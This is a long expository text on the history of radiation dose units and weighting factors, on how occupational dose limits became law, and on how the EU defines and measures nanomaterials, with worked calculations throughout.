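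Nuclear reactors and particle accelerators then exposed people to neutrons and fast charged particles, which the definition of the roentgen did not cover. Accelerators also produced X-rays of much higher energy, which made electron paths, already long in 1937, even longer. In 1962, physicists still found it difficult to measure exposure from X-rays above a few million electronvolts.

### Energy instead of ionization

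In 1950 the ICRU cut its membership to a chairman and twelve others, chosen for technical ability regardless of nationality. British and American committees had already circulated proposals for measuring dose as energy, and Taylor thought this made agreement relatively easy. At Copenhagen in 1953 the smaller commission defined *absorbed dose* as the energy that ionizing particles give per unit mass of the irradiated material at the place of interest. Its unit, the rad, was 100 ergs per gram, or 0.01 joules per kilogram. The definition covers any ionizing radiation and any material.

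The rad was a convenient size because one roentgen of medium-voltage X-rays gives soft tissue roughly one rad, so radiologists could carry their experience over to the new unit. The match was only approximate. Johnson, Li and Kimler (2024), in *Dosimetry*, put the energy that one roentgen deposits in water at 80 to 90 ergs per gram for the radiations researchers typically studied. For low-energy X-rays, the two units differ widely in bone, which absorbs several times as much energy as soft tissue.

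The most direct way to measure absorbed dose is to measure the heat it produces, but the heating is tiny. A dose of 6 joules per kilogram, about enough to redden skin, warms water by little more than a thousandth of a degree. Most laboratories instead used a small gas-filled cavity inside the material, a method that William Bragg and the British physicist Hal Gray had developed. Radiation releases electrons in the material, some of them cross the cavity, and an instrument collects the charge they produce in the gas. The absorbed dose in the material is then

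D = (Q / m) × (W/e) × s

Q is the charge, m is the mass of the gas, and W/e is the energy per unit of charge, as in the formula for a free-air chamber. The factor s compares how much energy electrons lose in the material and in the gas as they pass through the same mass of each. The method works only if the cavity is too small to disturb the flow of electrons. It also depends on tables of s and W, and in 1962 the ICRU changed its values by up to 2 percent for s and 1 percent for W.

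The rad was therefore defined before it was practical to use. Taylor recalled that the commission's members recognised in 1953 that people would need much more information to use it. The commission published a large body of technical data in its next report, in 1956.

### Why the roentgen stayed the same

The Copenhagen meeting also discussed the roentgen at length. Dutch and British members proposed a better definition, and the others accepted that their arguments were valid. The commission still kept the existing definition because it feared that any gain in precision might be offset by radiologists feeling that someone was changing their unit. Some members also expected the rad to make the roentgen less important, which made redefining it less urgent.

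The ICRU still had not properly defined the quantity that the roentgen measured, so people used "roentgen" for both the quantity and its unit. In 1956 the commission wanted to call the quantity "exposure". The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent advisory body that dates from the 1928 congress of radiology, objected because many legal documents on radiation protection used "dose" with the roentgen. The two bodies compromised on "exposure dose", which was easy to confuse with "absorbed dose". By 1962 most legal codes used the rad or a newer unit, the rem, so the ICRU dropped "dose" from the name, six years after it had first wanted to use "exposure".

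### Weighting for the type of radiation

Absorbed dose alone cannot predict harm, because a rad of alpha radiation does more damage than a rad of gamma radiation. An alpha particle, a fast helium nucleus, deposits its energy densely along a short track, while the electrons that gamma rays release spread theirs out. Biologists express the difference as *relative biological effectiveness* (RBE). If 10 rads of gamma rays and 1 rad of alpha radiation cause the same amount of a certain kind of damage, the RBE of the alpha radiation is 10. But RBE varies with the kind of damage, the tissue and the size of the dose, so regulators cannot look up a single value for it.

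In 1956 the ICRU multiplied the dose in rads by an RBE to get an "RBE dose" in rems. In 1962 it kept RBE for biological experiments and gave the number used in protection a different name, the *quality factor*. The product was the *dose equivalent*:

dose equivalent (rem) = absorbed dose (rad) × quality factor × any other modifying factors

The ICRU acknowledged that this left some theoretical questions open, including the physical dimensions of some of the quantities. It adopted the formula anyway because people working in radiation protection needed an unambiguous scale.

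A further problem was that radiation often reaches only part of the body. A nuclear worker who inhales plutonium may receive most of the dose in a few organs, while a colleague near a gamma source receives it everywhere. In 1977 the ICRP introduced a weighted sum over the organs, which it named "effective dose equivalent" the next year. It also adopted the new international units. The gray replaced the rad, and the sievert replaced the rem:

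1 gray (Gy) = 100 rad = 1 joule per kilogram

1 sievert (Sv) = 100 rem

In 1990 the ICRP simplified the calculation by replacing the quality factor, which applied at each point in the body, with a *radiation weighting factor*, w_R, which applies to the average dose in a whole organ. It called the result *equivalent dose*, and the sum over the organs became *effective dose*. "Equivalent dose" and "dose equivalent" are now two different quantities with the same unit. *Basis for Dosimetric Quantities Used in Radiological Protection* (Dietze, Eckerman and colleagues, 2005), a draft for the next revision, proposed "radiation-weighted dose" to end the confusion, but the ICRP kept "equivalent dose" in 2007.

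### One calculation

The equivalent dose H in an organ is the absorbed dose D from each type of radiation, multiplied by that radiation's weight and added up:

H = Σ w_R × D

The effective dose E is the equivalent dose H_T in each organ or tissue T, multiplied by a *tissue weighting factor* w_T and added up over the body:

E = Σ w_T × H_T

The ICRP's 2007 recommendations set the radiation weight at 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and electrons, 2 for protons and 20 for alpha particles. For neutrons, the weight rises with energy from 2.5 for the slowest to about 20.7 at one million electronvolts, then falls. The tissue weight of the lungs is 0.12.

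Suppose that a worker inhales a substance that emits alpha particles, and that the lungs absorb an average of 1 milligray while no other organ receives a significant dose. Then

H = 20 × 1 mGy = 20 mSv

E = 0.12 × 20 mSv = 2.4 mSv

The tissue weights add up to 1, so 2.4 milligray of gamma radiation spread evenly over the body would also give an effective dose of 2.4 millisieverts. The ICRP treats the two exposures as carrying about the same overall risk of cancer and hereditary disease. If the worker also received 1 milligray of gamma radiation over the whole body, the total effective dose would be 3.4 millisieverts.

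### Measurement and judgement

The 1 milligray in this example is an absorbed dose, a physical quantity for which national laboratories have primary standards. The weights of 20 and 0.12 are the ICRP's judgements. For alpha particles, the limited human data suggest an RBE of about 10 to 20 for lung and liver cancer and less for bone cancer and leukaemia. The ICRP uses 20 for every organ because a single number is easier to apply and it found no compelling reason in the newer data to change it. A weight of 10 would reduce the effective dose in the example from 2.4 to 1.2 millisieverts.

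The tissue weights reflect judgements about how serious different illnesses are, as well as data on how often radiation causes them. According to Dietze and colleagues, the ICRP based the 1977 weights on the risks of fatal cancer and serious hereditary disease. In 1990 it also took account of the severity of the disease and the years of life lost. For the 2007 weights it relied largely on how many people develop cancer instead of how many die of it. The main changes were:

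| Tissue | 1977 | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonads | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Breast | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Lung | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Red bone marrow | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Thyroid | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| All other tissues | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The weight for the gonads fell because estimates of hereditary risk fell. Counting cases instead of deaths probably helped raise the weight for the breast, since many people survive breast cancer. The lung example comes to 2.4 millisieverts under all three sets of weights. But an X-ray dose of 3 milligray to the breasts alone would give 0.45 millisieverts with the 1977 weights, 0.15 with those of 1990 and 0.36 with those of 2007, even though the tissue absorbs the same energy each time.

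The radiation weights changed too. The weight for protons fell from 5 in 1990 to 2 in 2007. For neutrons, the ICRP replaced a set of steps with a smooth curve because most people exposed to neutrons encounter a range of energies. It warned that the curve did not mean the underlying data were more precise.

For regulatory purposes, the ICRP treats its models and weights as fixed by convention and therefore free of uncertainty. The legal ohm was also exact by definition, but physicists could measure its difference from the absolute ohm to within a few parts in a hundred thousand. The gap between effective dose and actual harm is much harder to measure, because at low doses the extra cancers are too few to distinguish from those that would occur anyway.

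### What a badge measures

No instrument can measure effective dose, because effective dose is defined for a "Reference Person", an average of a standard man and a standard woman. An instrument would have to record the average dose in more than twenty organs and tissues of a living person, and the result would still apply only to that person. The ICRP represents the standard man and woman with computer models built from medical scans, in which small blocks make up organs of standard mass. Physicists simulate radiation entering these models and calculate the dose to each organ.

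A worker's badge therefore measures a simpler *operational quantity*, which is meant to give a slightly cautious estimate of effective dose. The ICRU developed these quantities in reports from 1985 onwards. The main one for badges is the dose equivalent in soft tissue 10 millimetres below the point where the worker wears the badge. For skin, the depth is 0.07 millimetres. Instruments that monitor a room measure a related quantity, the dose equivalent 10 millimetres deep in a standard sphere of tissue-like material.

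These quantities still use the quality factor, which depends on how much energy L a charged particle deposits along each micrometre of its track in water. With L in thousands of electronvolts per micrometre, the factor is

1 if L is below 10

0.32L − 2.2 if L is between 10 and 100

300/√L if L is above 100

The factor reaches about 30 when L is 100 and then declines. The badge reading and the effective dose therefore differ both in their weights and in the parts of the body they cover. In routine work, the ICRP accepts the badge reading as a good enough estimate of the effective dose from radiation outside the body, particularly when the reading is below the legal limit.

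A badge would have missed the alpha dose in the lung example, because alpha particles cannot get out of the body. The employer would have to estimate how much the worker inhaled by testing urine or faeces, or by scanning the whole body with a detector. A model of how the substance moves through the body then gives the dose over the next fifty years, all of which the ICRP assigns to the year of intake. Physicists can measure absorbed dose in principle, but in practice the 1 milligray in the lungs would come from a model.

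### The revision now under way

For X-rays and gamma rays, the current operational quantities give acceptable estimates of effective dose between 70,000 and 3 million electronvolts, according to the ICRU. They overestimate it at lower energies, because low-energy X-rays may reach a depth of 10 millimetres but few reach the deeper organs, and they underestimate it at higher energies. ICRU Report 95, published jointly with the ICRP in 2020, proposes replacing these quantities. Under the new definitions, a physicist multiplies the number of particles arriving at a point by a coefficient calculated with the same body models that the ICRP uses for effective dose. The coefficients cover protons, muons, pions and helium ions as well as photons, electrons and neutrons.

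The proposal is more consistent, but it means redesigning instruments and changing how laboratories calibrate them. The German aerospace centre, DLR (2023), reported that when the ICRU consulted people on a draft in 2017, one summary of the responses was "majority in favor in principle, opposed in practice". Airlines calculate their crews' exposure to cosmic radiation with computer models, which scientists check with detectors on aircraft. DLR objected that the new definitions would effectively rule out such checks, presumably because the detectors record the energy that radiation deposits without identifying each particle that arrives.

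The ICRU recommended a "gradual and prudent" period of adoption. At a conference in June 2026, Hajek, de Souza Santos and colleagues still described adoption as an upcoming decision (*Advancing Radiation Protection*, 2026). They listed unresolved concerns, including the cost to governments and the effect on current practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency, where Hajek works, has prepared a technical document on the change and plans workshops in Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region.

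The ICRP is also revising its own quantities. ICRP (2021) concluded that limits for the skin, hands, feet and lens of the eye should be set in absorbed dose, in grays, which would leave equivalent dose as only a step in calculating effective dose. A group is reviewing the radiation weights, and ICRP (2026) expects a draft for its critical reviewers in 2027. The ICRP aims to publish new general recommendations around 2030.

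### Whether anyone ever settled radiation dose

Committees are still changing how to express a radiation dose more than 120 years after Röntgen's discovery. The weights used to calculate equivalent and effective dose have arguably never been settled, and regulators have always relied on unfinished versions of them. Absorbed dose, however, has been stable. Its 1953 definition survives in substance, and the change from rads to grays only divided the numbers by 100.

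The usual defence, that each version was good enough for its use, works well for people who receive gamma rays evenly over the whole body. Gamma rays have a weight of 1 and the tissue weights always add up to 1, so 1 milligray gave 1 millisievert in 1977, 1990 and 2007. The revisions made more difference to uneven exposures and to radiation such as neutrons and protons. A dose of 5 milligray from protons counted as 25 millisieverts under the 1990 weights and 10 under the 2007 weights, which could decide whether a worker had exceeded a limit.

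The ICRP considers earlier dose estimates adequate and generally advises against recalculating them, so a long-serving worker's total may combine doses calculated with different weights. This keeps past decisions stable but makes the total slightly inconsistent.

The defence fails for some of the earlier measures. Erythema doses differed almost fourfold between clinics, which was too much for safe treatment, and the roentgen was no use for measuring neutron exposure. Yet waiting for a perfect definition would have been worse. The ICRU quoted Bertrand Russell's remark about the history of mathematics that "too much rigor too early imposed stifles the imagination" and that standards have to tighten later. The roentgen roughly followed this course. Physicists agreed on a workable definition in 1928, but the ICRU did not properly name and define the quantity it measures until 1962.

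Effective dose is also suitable only for planning protection and checking that people stay within dose limits. The ICRP advises against using it to study the causes of disease or to estimate one person's risk. An expert judging whether radiation caused a particular worker's lung cancer needs the absorbed dose to the lungs, the type of radiation, and risk data for someone of that worker's age and sex.

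## When radiation dose limits became law

The roentgen gave people a unit for the radiation someone had received, but it didn't tell them what the limit should be. The physicist Arthur Mutscheller made the first attempt to set a limit for workers in 1925, three years before the roentgen existed. Doctors already used the term *tolerance dose* for the most radiation a patient's tissue could take. Mutscheller wanted an equivalent for staff, who received small amounts every working day for years.

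### A hundredth of an erythema dose

Mutscheller calculated that staff in several well-run X-ray departments received about a hundredth of an erythema dose (the dose that reddens skin in one sitting) each month, and he concluded that anything weaker was harmless. At that rate, a worker would take 20,000 working hours, or about eight years, to accumulate a full erythema dose. The limit was therefore based on good practice in a few workplaces, and nobody had shown that a slightly larger dose did any harm.

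Hermann Wintz, whose clinic had introduced the unit skin dose, converted the figure to roentgens in the League of Nations' *Protective Measures against Dangers resulting from the Use of Radium* (1931). A survey had put the average erythema dose at 550 German R, or about 600 r, so

600 r / 100 = 6 r a month

Spread over 25 working days, 6 r is 0.24 r a day. That figure was less exact than it looks, because clinics' erythema doses varied almost fourfold, and a hundredth of one could be anything from 3.2 to 11.7 r.

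Other estimates differed even more. One author wanted a limit of 1 r a month. Two others reported that someone had received 0.7 percent of an erythema dose every day for six years, or about 4 r a day, without ill effects. That is about a hundred times the rate the first author would have allowed. Wintz's own experience suggested that ten times Mutscheller's figure was safe, but he recommended Mutscheller's because he thought a general standard should err towards caution.

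Wintz believed the real margin was larger still, because skin recovers between doses. When his clinic spread one skin dose over five days, the effect was about 35 percent weaker than in a single sitting. He extrapolated this to years of exposure and estimated that skin could tolerate about ten times as much. He also compared radiation to poisons that the body gets used to.

This reasoning applied to effects doctors could look for, such as reddened skin and perhaps changes in the blood. It was a poor guide to harm that appears decades later or in a worker's children. Mould's entry for 1927 lists Hermann Muller's evidence that radiation may cause mutations with no threshold dose. That was seven years before the first official limits, and if Muller was right, no tolerance dose could be entirely harmless.

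### Limits in millimetres of lead

Most safety rules around 1930 specified the thickness of lead between the worker and the X-ray tube, the worker's distance from the tube, and working hours, rather than a dose to the worker. Inspectors could check all of these without measuring any radiation. The international recommendations called for 1 millimetre of lead for tubes of up to 75,000 volts and 4 millimetres at 200,000 volts. They also limited staff to seven hours a day and five days a week, with at least a month's holiday a year. Russia allowed only four hours a day.

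One country's rules in the League of Nations survey did include a dose. They required enough protection that a worker would take 10,000 hours to reach an erythema dose, which allowed twice Mutscheller's rate. These rules may not have been law, because some of the rules in the survey came from professional societies.

Lead thickness was a rough proxy for dose. The rules based the required thickness on the tube's voltage but not its current, although ten times the current sends ten times the radiation through the same lead. Richard Glocker and a colleague measured the radiation behind 1 millimetre of lead, 30 centimetres from an 80,000-volt tube, and found that it was forty times the tolerance dose.

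Lead also made a wide safety margin cheap. A thickness d reduces the dose rate from D₀ to

D = D₀ × e^(−μd)

where μ depends on the voltage. At 200,000 volts it is about 16.2 per centimetre, so reducing the dose tenfold takes

d = ln 10 / 16.2 ≈ 0.14 centimetres

If the tolerance dose was ten times too high, a clinic could correct the mistake by adding 1.4 millimetres of lead. Wintz suspected that Mutscheller's limit was much stricter than necessary, but when he measured his own treatment rooms, the doses were all below it. When a tenfold safety margin takes so little extra lead, rule-makers have less need to know exactly where harm begins.

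### The two limits of 1934

In 1934 the international committee that later became the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommended a limit of 0.2 roentgen a day. Its American counterpart, now the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), chose 0.1 roentgen a day, according to *Radiation Standards Setting Organizations and Their Roles*. *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* dates the American limit to 1936, probably because the American committee's X-ray handbook came out that year.

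The American limit of 0.1 r a day and the international limit of 0.2 r could both have come from rounding down Mutscheller's 0.24 r. At least part of the difference between them was probably because they applied to different measurements. The American limit applied to a reading in air, while the international one is usually understood as a reading at the surface of the body, which includes radiation that the body scatters back. If scatter adds 40 percent, 0.2 r at the skin is equivalent to about 0.14 r in air. If it adds 80 percent, as Grebe had estimated for deep therapy, the equivalent is 0.11 r, almost the same as the American limit.

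Neither limit had legal force, since both committees were private and their advice was "purely advisory", but governments used it anyway. The American limit stayed in place through the Second World War, and the Manhattan Project applied it to its workers.

### The first binding limits

An East German workplace safety regulation, published in January 1955 in the state's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1955), set an early limit with clear legal force. It limited exposure at an X-ray workplace to 0.3 r a week, measured free in air, and allowed 1.5 r for hands and feet. Germany issued an X-ray ordinance for non-medical workplaces in 1941, and Sweden passed a radiation protection act the same year, so these or other early rules may contain an older limit.

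The East German regulation linked the limit to a system of measurement. Operators had to measure the highest exposure at each place where staff normally stood, with the machine at its full continuous rating, and post the results on the wall. They could use only types of instrument that the national office for weights and measures had approved. That office, or an institute it appointed, tested each instrument before use and again every two years, the interval American rules now set for instruments that check mammography machines. If anyone disputed a reading, the office's decision was final. According to the Gesetzblatt der DDR, safety inspectors also had to examine each installation every two years, but they could grant exemptions in justified cases.

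In the United States, dose limits became binding after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission issued rules for the companies it licensed, as Part 20 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. The whole-body limit was 0.3 rem in any seven days, and a company that broke the rules could lose its licence. The regulation counted one roentgen of X-rays or gamma rays as one rem, so companies could keep using instruments calibrated in roentgens.

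The commission had authority over nuclear materials but not X-ray machines, so the first federal dose limits for workers did not cover the hospital X-ray staff for whom Mutscheller had devised the tolerance dose.

Western Europe followed through Euratom, the atomic energy community that six countries founded in 1957. Article 30 of its treaty, as a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the West German parliament, quotes it, required basic standards that included maximum permissible doses. The Euratom directive of February 1959 limited a worker's total dose, in rems, to

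5 × (N − 18)

where N is the worker's age in years, with no more than 3 rem in any thirteen weeks. A worker aged 30 could have accumulated at most 60 rem. The directive bound governments, which then had to pass their own laws. West Germany issued an ordinance for radioactive materials in 1960 but a general one for X-rays only in 1973. Britain, which was outside Euratom, regulated sealed radioactive sources in factories in 1961 and unsealed ones in 1968.

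The roentgen had existed for 27 years when the East German limit appeared and 29 when the American one did. Measurement accounts for only a small part of that delay. National laboratories had compared their standards by 1931, and the committees had agreed on numerical limits by 1934. For the next twenty years the main users of X-rays were doctors, whose profession largely regulated itself. Governments took a stronger interest once they were licensing reactors.

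### Film badges

The East German regulation required checks of the workplace, while the American and British rules relied heavily on devices that workers wore. American companies had to provide a device to anyone likely to receive more than a quarter of the dose limit. The usual device was a *film badge*, a piece of photographic film in a holder. A laboratory developed the film and compared it with films that had received known doses.

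People used photographic materials to monitor radiation exposure long before dose limits became law. Mould records that someone used a small photographic plate this way in 1907. According to Dimitrokali and Rentetzi, the American physicist Edith Quimby began monitoring laboratory workers in 1923, when dental film was the standard material. Film reacts much more strongly to low-energy X-rays than to gamma rays, so the same darkening can mean very different exposures. By 1926 Quimby was addressing this by covering parts of the film with filters. Comparing the darkness of the covered and uncovered parts shows roughly how penetrating the radiation was, so the laboratory can correct for it.

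The wide margin made the remaining errors tolerable. If a badge read 30 percent low and showed 0.3 r for the week, the worker had actually received about 0.43 r. Wintz thought people could safely receive about 14 r a week, so by his estimate the error would not have affected the worker's health.

A margin of this kind does not help an employer accused of exceeding the 0.3 limit by a few percent, since a badge that is 30 percent off cannot show whether the exposure was over the limit. The regulators could accept this because most exposures in well-run workplaces were so far below the limit that an error of that size rarely changed whether they were judged to comply.

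### How the limits came down

| Date | Source | Limit | Roughly, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Mutscheller | 1/100 erythema dose a month | 72 r |
| 1934 | International committee | 0.2 r a day | 60 r |
| 1934 | American committee | 0.1 r a day | 30 r |
| About 1950 | Both committees | 0.3 r a week, in air | 15 r |
| Late 1950s | Both committees | 5 rem a year on average | 5 rem |
| 1990 | ICRP | 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years | 2 rem |

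Some of the yearly figures are exposures in air and others are doses to the body, so they show only the general scale. The limit fell by a factor of about 36 from the first figure to the last.

The reduction around 1950 reflected the new nuclear industry. More people were working with radiation, and much of it was more penetrating than the old X-rays, so the same reading at the skin meant a higher dose to the bone marrow. The American committee also stopped presenting the limit as the point below which radiation was harmless. Its 1954 guidance replaced the tolerance dose with a "maximum permissible dose" and suggested that low exposures carried an "acceptable risk".

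The cut in the late 1950s came mostly from concern about mutations, which fallout from nuclear tests had turned into a public issue. Mutations can pass to descendants, so the concern was the total dose to everyone who might have children. In 1990 the ICRP responded to studies of survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings. As the survivors aged, more of them developed cancer than earlier estimates had predicted, and physicists had also revised their estimated doses. The ICRP still allowed up to 50 millisieverts (5 rem) in a single year, and the United States kept that as its annual limit when it rewrote Part 20 in 1991.

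Better instruments for monitoring workers played little part in these reductions. The roentgen and the film badge were already good enough to enforce a limit of 5 rem a year. The committees of 1934 lacked decades of data on people who had received known doses.

### Were the early limits too high?

By present estimates, the early limits were much too high. A worker who received 0.1 r a day for ten years would have accumulated about 300 r, or 2.6 gray in air, which is roughly 2.6 sieverts if the radiation penetrated the whole body evenly. At the ICRP's 2007 risk estimate for adult workers, about 4 percent per sievert, that dose would cause around ten additional cancers in every hundred workers. Ten years at 5 rem a year would cause about two, and ten years at 20 millisieverts a year fewer than one. The estimate of ten is probably too high for X-ray staff, because many of the X-rays they were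 exposed to were too soft to reach the deeper organs. The international limit allowed twice as much exposure, or somewhat less after correcting for scatter.

Most people in good clinics received less than the limits allowed. Measurements at clinics in Cleveland and New York in the 1920s found at most 24 R a year, slightly below what the American limit of 1934 would permit. Because the limits were based on good practice, they made a difference only at clinics that didn't already follow it. Wintz believed that staff in the years of poor shielding had received about a hundred times the tolerance dose. If he was right, doses fell more in the move from no limit to Mutscheller's crude one than through all the later reductions combined, though better tubes were partly responsible.

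It is therefore hard to argue that the committees should have waited for better science. A stronger criticism is that they could have chosen a lower limit in 1934. Muller's work was already in print, another 1.4 millimetres of lead was affordable in most treatment rooms, and one author had proposed a limit of 1 r a month. That limit, equal to 12 r a year, is a little below the one both committees adopted around 1950. Radiologists who examined patients on a fluorescent screen would have found it harder to meet, because they had to stand close to the beam.

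Dimitrokali and Rentetzi describe a more political criticism. From the late 1960s, critics accused the ICRP and the NCRP of favouring the nuclear industry, and pointed out that the same experts sat on both bodies and held government posts. The most prominent of these experts was Lauriston Taylor, who chaired the NCRP until 1977. He answered the critics by appealing to the scientists' integrity. As an expert witness for the US Department of Justice, he was sceptical of claims that small doses had injured people. Dimitrokali and Rentetzi find his answer inadequate because setting a limit also involves social and political judgements. The change from a "tolerance" dose to an "acceptable" risk supports their view, since physicists can measure a worker's dose but have no special authority to decide what risk the worker should accept.

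## Defining a nanomaterial in European Union law

Lawmakers who want special rules for nanomaterials first have to say which materials they mean, whereas the people who set the first radiation limits did not have to argue about what an X-ray was. Two powders with the same chemical formula can behave differently in the body if one has much finer particles. If the law treated them as one substance, a company could test the coarse powder and use the results to sell the fine one.

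According to the European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022), the definition had to give a yes-or-no answer for any material, because the answer decides whether extra requirements apply. The Commission rejected a test based on "novel properties" because it would be hard to enforce and would change over time. It rejected hazard because the extra requirements exist to find out whether a material is hazardous. It chose particle size because that is the only feature all nanomaterials share.

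Size is an awkward test because materials show no particular change at 100 nanometres (nm), the usual upper limit. Some change abruptly as their particles shrink, and others change gradually. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) states that the limit is based on general consensus and that no scientific evidence supports that exact value. A powder also contains particles of many sizes, so a definition has to specify what share of them must be within the limit.

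### The definitions of 2011 and 2022

The European Parliament called for a science-based definition in April 2009. Lövestam, Rauscher and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, then proposed size as the only defining property (*Considerations on a Definition of Nanomaterial for Regulatory Purposes*, 2010).

Under the 2011 definition, a natural, incidental or manufactured material is a nanomaterial if at least 50 percent of its particles, by number, have one or more external dimensions between 1 and 100 nm. A wide flake 20 nm thick therefore counts toward the 50 percent. Particles often stick together in loose clumps (agglomerates) or fuse into solid ones (aggregates). The laboratory has to count the individual particles in both, because they may keep their special properties while clumped or later break free.

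The Commission's scientific advisers had suggested a threshold of 0.15 percent, roughly the share of a bell curve that lies more than three standard deviations below the average. The Commission thought this would cover far too many ordinary materials. It chose 50 percent because a material usually takes its name from its main component, and conceded in a later review that this was a convention.

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) kept the size range and the 50 percent, and changed several other elements:

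| Element | 2011 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Contains particles | Consists of solid particles; single molecules do not count |
| Clumps | Count the particles inside | Count the particles inside if they are identifiable |
| Threshold | 50%, or as low as 1% where specific concerns justify it | 50% |
| Particles thinner than 1 nm | Three named carbon materials count | Any long rod, tube or plate counts |
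| Very large particles | Count | Laboratories may ignore those over 100 micrometres in two dimensions |
| Surface area per unit volume | Above 60 m²/cm³ can show that a material is a nanomaterial | Below 6 m²/cm³ means it is not |

The word "identifiable" makes the definition easier to enforce, because it limits the count to particles that instruments can distinguish. A material's legal category could therefore change if a better microscope distinguished more of its particles.

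### Counting by number or by mass

Suppose that 1 percent of a powder's mass is in spheres 50 nm across and 99 percent is in spheres 500 nm across, all of the same substance. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so a large sphere weighs as much as 1,000 small ones. For every 99 large spheres there are therefore 1,000 small ones, and the small ones' share by number is

1,000 / (1,000 + 99) ≈ 91 percent

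The powder is a nanomaterial, though 99 percent of its mass is in large particles. Even if the small spheres made up only 0.1 percent of the mass, they would still be about half of the particles. A laboratory whose instrument cannot detect the small spheres would report that no particles are below 100 nm.

Other definitions use mass. A US reporting rule of 2017 exempts materials with less than 1 percent by weight in the nanoscale range, and chemical industry associations proposed a threshold of 10 percent. If the small spheres were 0.5 percent of the mass, they would be 83 percent of the particles, so the powder would be a nanomaterial in the EU but exempt from the US rule.

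The Commission chose to count particles rather than weigh them because a few large particles can hide a great many small ones in a measurement of mass. It argued that testers need to know that small particles are present before they choose their methods, but it did not claim that the number of particles determines how toxic a material is. Industry groups replied that many powders with a long record of safe use contain fine particles that make up very little of the mass but most of the particle count.

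Surface area offers a cheaper check. A sphere of diameter d has a surface area of 6/d per unit of volume, which is 60 m²/cm³ at 100 nm and 6 m²/cm³ at 1,000 nm. For the example powder, the figure is

0.01 × 120 + 0.99 × 12 ≈ 13 m²/cm³

This is between 6 and 60, so neither the 2011 rule nor the 2022 rule determines whether the material is a nanomaterial, and someone has to count particles.

The lower limit of 6 m²/cm³ came from tests on many commercial materials, which found no nanomaterials below it. In theory, a powder made mostly of nanoscale particles could still fall below the limit. If 0.1 percent of its mass were in 50 nm spheres and the rest in 2,000 nm spheres, about 98 percent of its particles would be 50 nm spheres. Its surface area would be only about 3 m²/cm³, however, so it would not be a nanomaterial under the 2022 definition.

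### What each instrument detects

*Electron microscopy* produces images in which a person or a program measures particles one by one, including many of those inside clumps, so it is the most direct test of the legal definition. However, it is slow and can miss small particles that lie behind large ones. Flakes tend to lie flat, so their width is visible in the image but their thickness is not.

*Dynamic light scattering* takes less than an hour. A laser shines through a suspension of particles, and the instrument estimates their size from how quickly they move. A clump moves as one body, so the instrument measures the clump, not the individual particles in it. A 30 nm particle also scatters about 1,300 times less light than a 100 nm one, so a few large particles can mask many small ones. Software then converts the light signal into numbers of particles, usually assuming they are all spheres,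 and this conversion can greatly magnify small errors.

*Centrifuges* spin the suspension so that larger particles settle sooner, and sorting the particles this way before measuring them makes the small ones easier to detect. In *Validity range of centrifuges for the regulation of nanomaterials*, Wohlleben (2012) tested several techniques on mixtures of two known sizes, much like the example powder. An ultracentrifuge identified the small particles when they made up 14 to 99.9 percent of the total by number. Wohlleben, who works for the chemical company BASF, warned that such techniques work only if the clumps have been broken up reasonably well.

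*Gas adsorption* measures how much nitrogen sticks to a dry powder, and the powder's surface area and average particle size are calculated from that amount. Clumps don't need to be broken up first, but the method cannot show the range of sizes, and tiny pores in the particles make them appear smaller than they are.

These techniques measure different properties, all called "size". The EU food safety authority's *Guidance on risk assessment of the application of nanoscience and nanotechnologies* therefore describes the results as "method-defined". The measurand, the quantity to be measured, is incompletely defined. The legal definition refers to a particle's external dimensions without specifying how to measure them on an irregular grain, and the Commission's review found that a single prescribed measurand is often unattainable.

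### How well the instruments agreed

NanoDefine, an EU-funded research project, tested how much this matters. *How reliably can a material be classified as a nanomaterial?* (Babick, Mielke and colleagues, 2016) reports 174 analyses of 15 materials by nine organisations. Six were well-behaved test suspensions, and nine were commercial powders such as pigments and fillers. The team judged each technique mainly by the median particle size it measured, which is the size that half of the particles fall below. A material with a median below 100 nm is generally a nanomaterial.

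Electron microscopy gave a median particle size of about 125 nm for kaolin, a clay made of flakes, which would make it an ordinary material. Gas adsorption gave 48 nm, probably because it was sensitive to the thickness of the flakes. The law requires only one small dimension, so kaolin may well be a nanomaterial that electron microscopy, the most trusted method, misclassifies.

X-ray scattering, which is insensitive to large particles, classified two grades of barium sulfate wrongly. It gave 103 nm for the finer grade and 54 nm for the coarser one, while microscopy gave medians of about 30 nm for the finer grade and 212 to 280 nm for the coarser one.

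One test suspension contained silica particles of several sizes, 61 percent of them below 100 nm when measured by microscope. Most techniques missed the smallest particles, around 25 to 30 nm, and this suspension caused most of the disagreements over classification.

Repeated measurements with the same technique mostly varied by less than 5 percent, but results from different techniques often differed by a factor of two. As with the ohm, the scatter of repeated readings was a poor guide to accuracy. Results from the electron microscopes agreed within 20 percent for 8 of the 15 materials and within a factor of two for the rest, and they agreed on whether each material was above or below 100 nm.

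Babick and colleagues concluded that laboratories can classify a broad range of materials reliably if the median particle size is below 50 nm or above 150 nm. They expect even electron microscopy laboratories to disagree about materials between those sizes. They recommended starting with a quick technique and using a microscope for unclear cases. If a centrifuge or light scattering gives a median above 250 nm, the material is usually not a nanomaterial, while a median below 40 nm strongly suggests that it is.

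The overall agreement somewhat overstates how well the testing works, because most of the materials were far from the 100 nm threshold. The team also had no validated test to compare the results with, so it used the electron microscope as its reference, which can be wrong, as it was for kaolin.

According to the Commission's review, the JRC's own reports similarly concluded that adequate methods exist for many materials, but that no single method works for all of them and probably none ever will. Rauscher, Kestens and colleagues (2023) published official guidance with a decision tree for identifying nanomaterials. Some basic questions were still open two years later, including how many particles a laboratory should count, which Wouters, Kestens and colleagues (2025) studied in *Assessing particle count in electron microscopy measurements of nanomaterials*.

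### From recommendation to binding law

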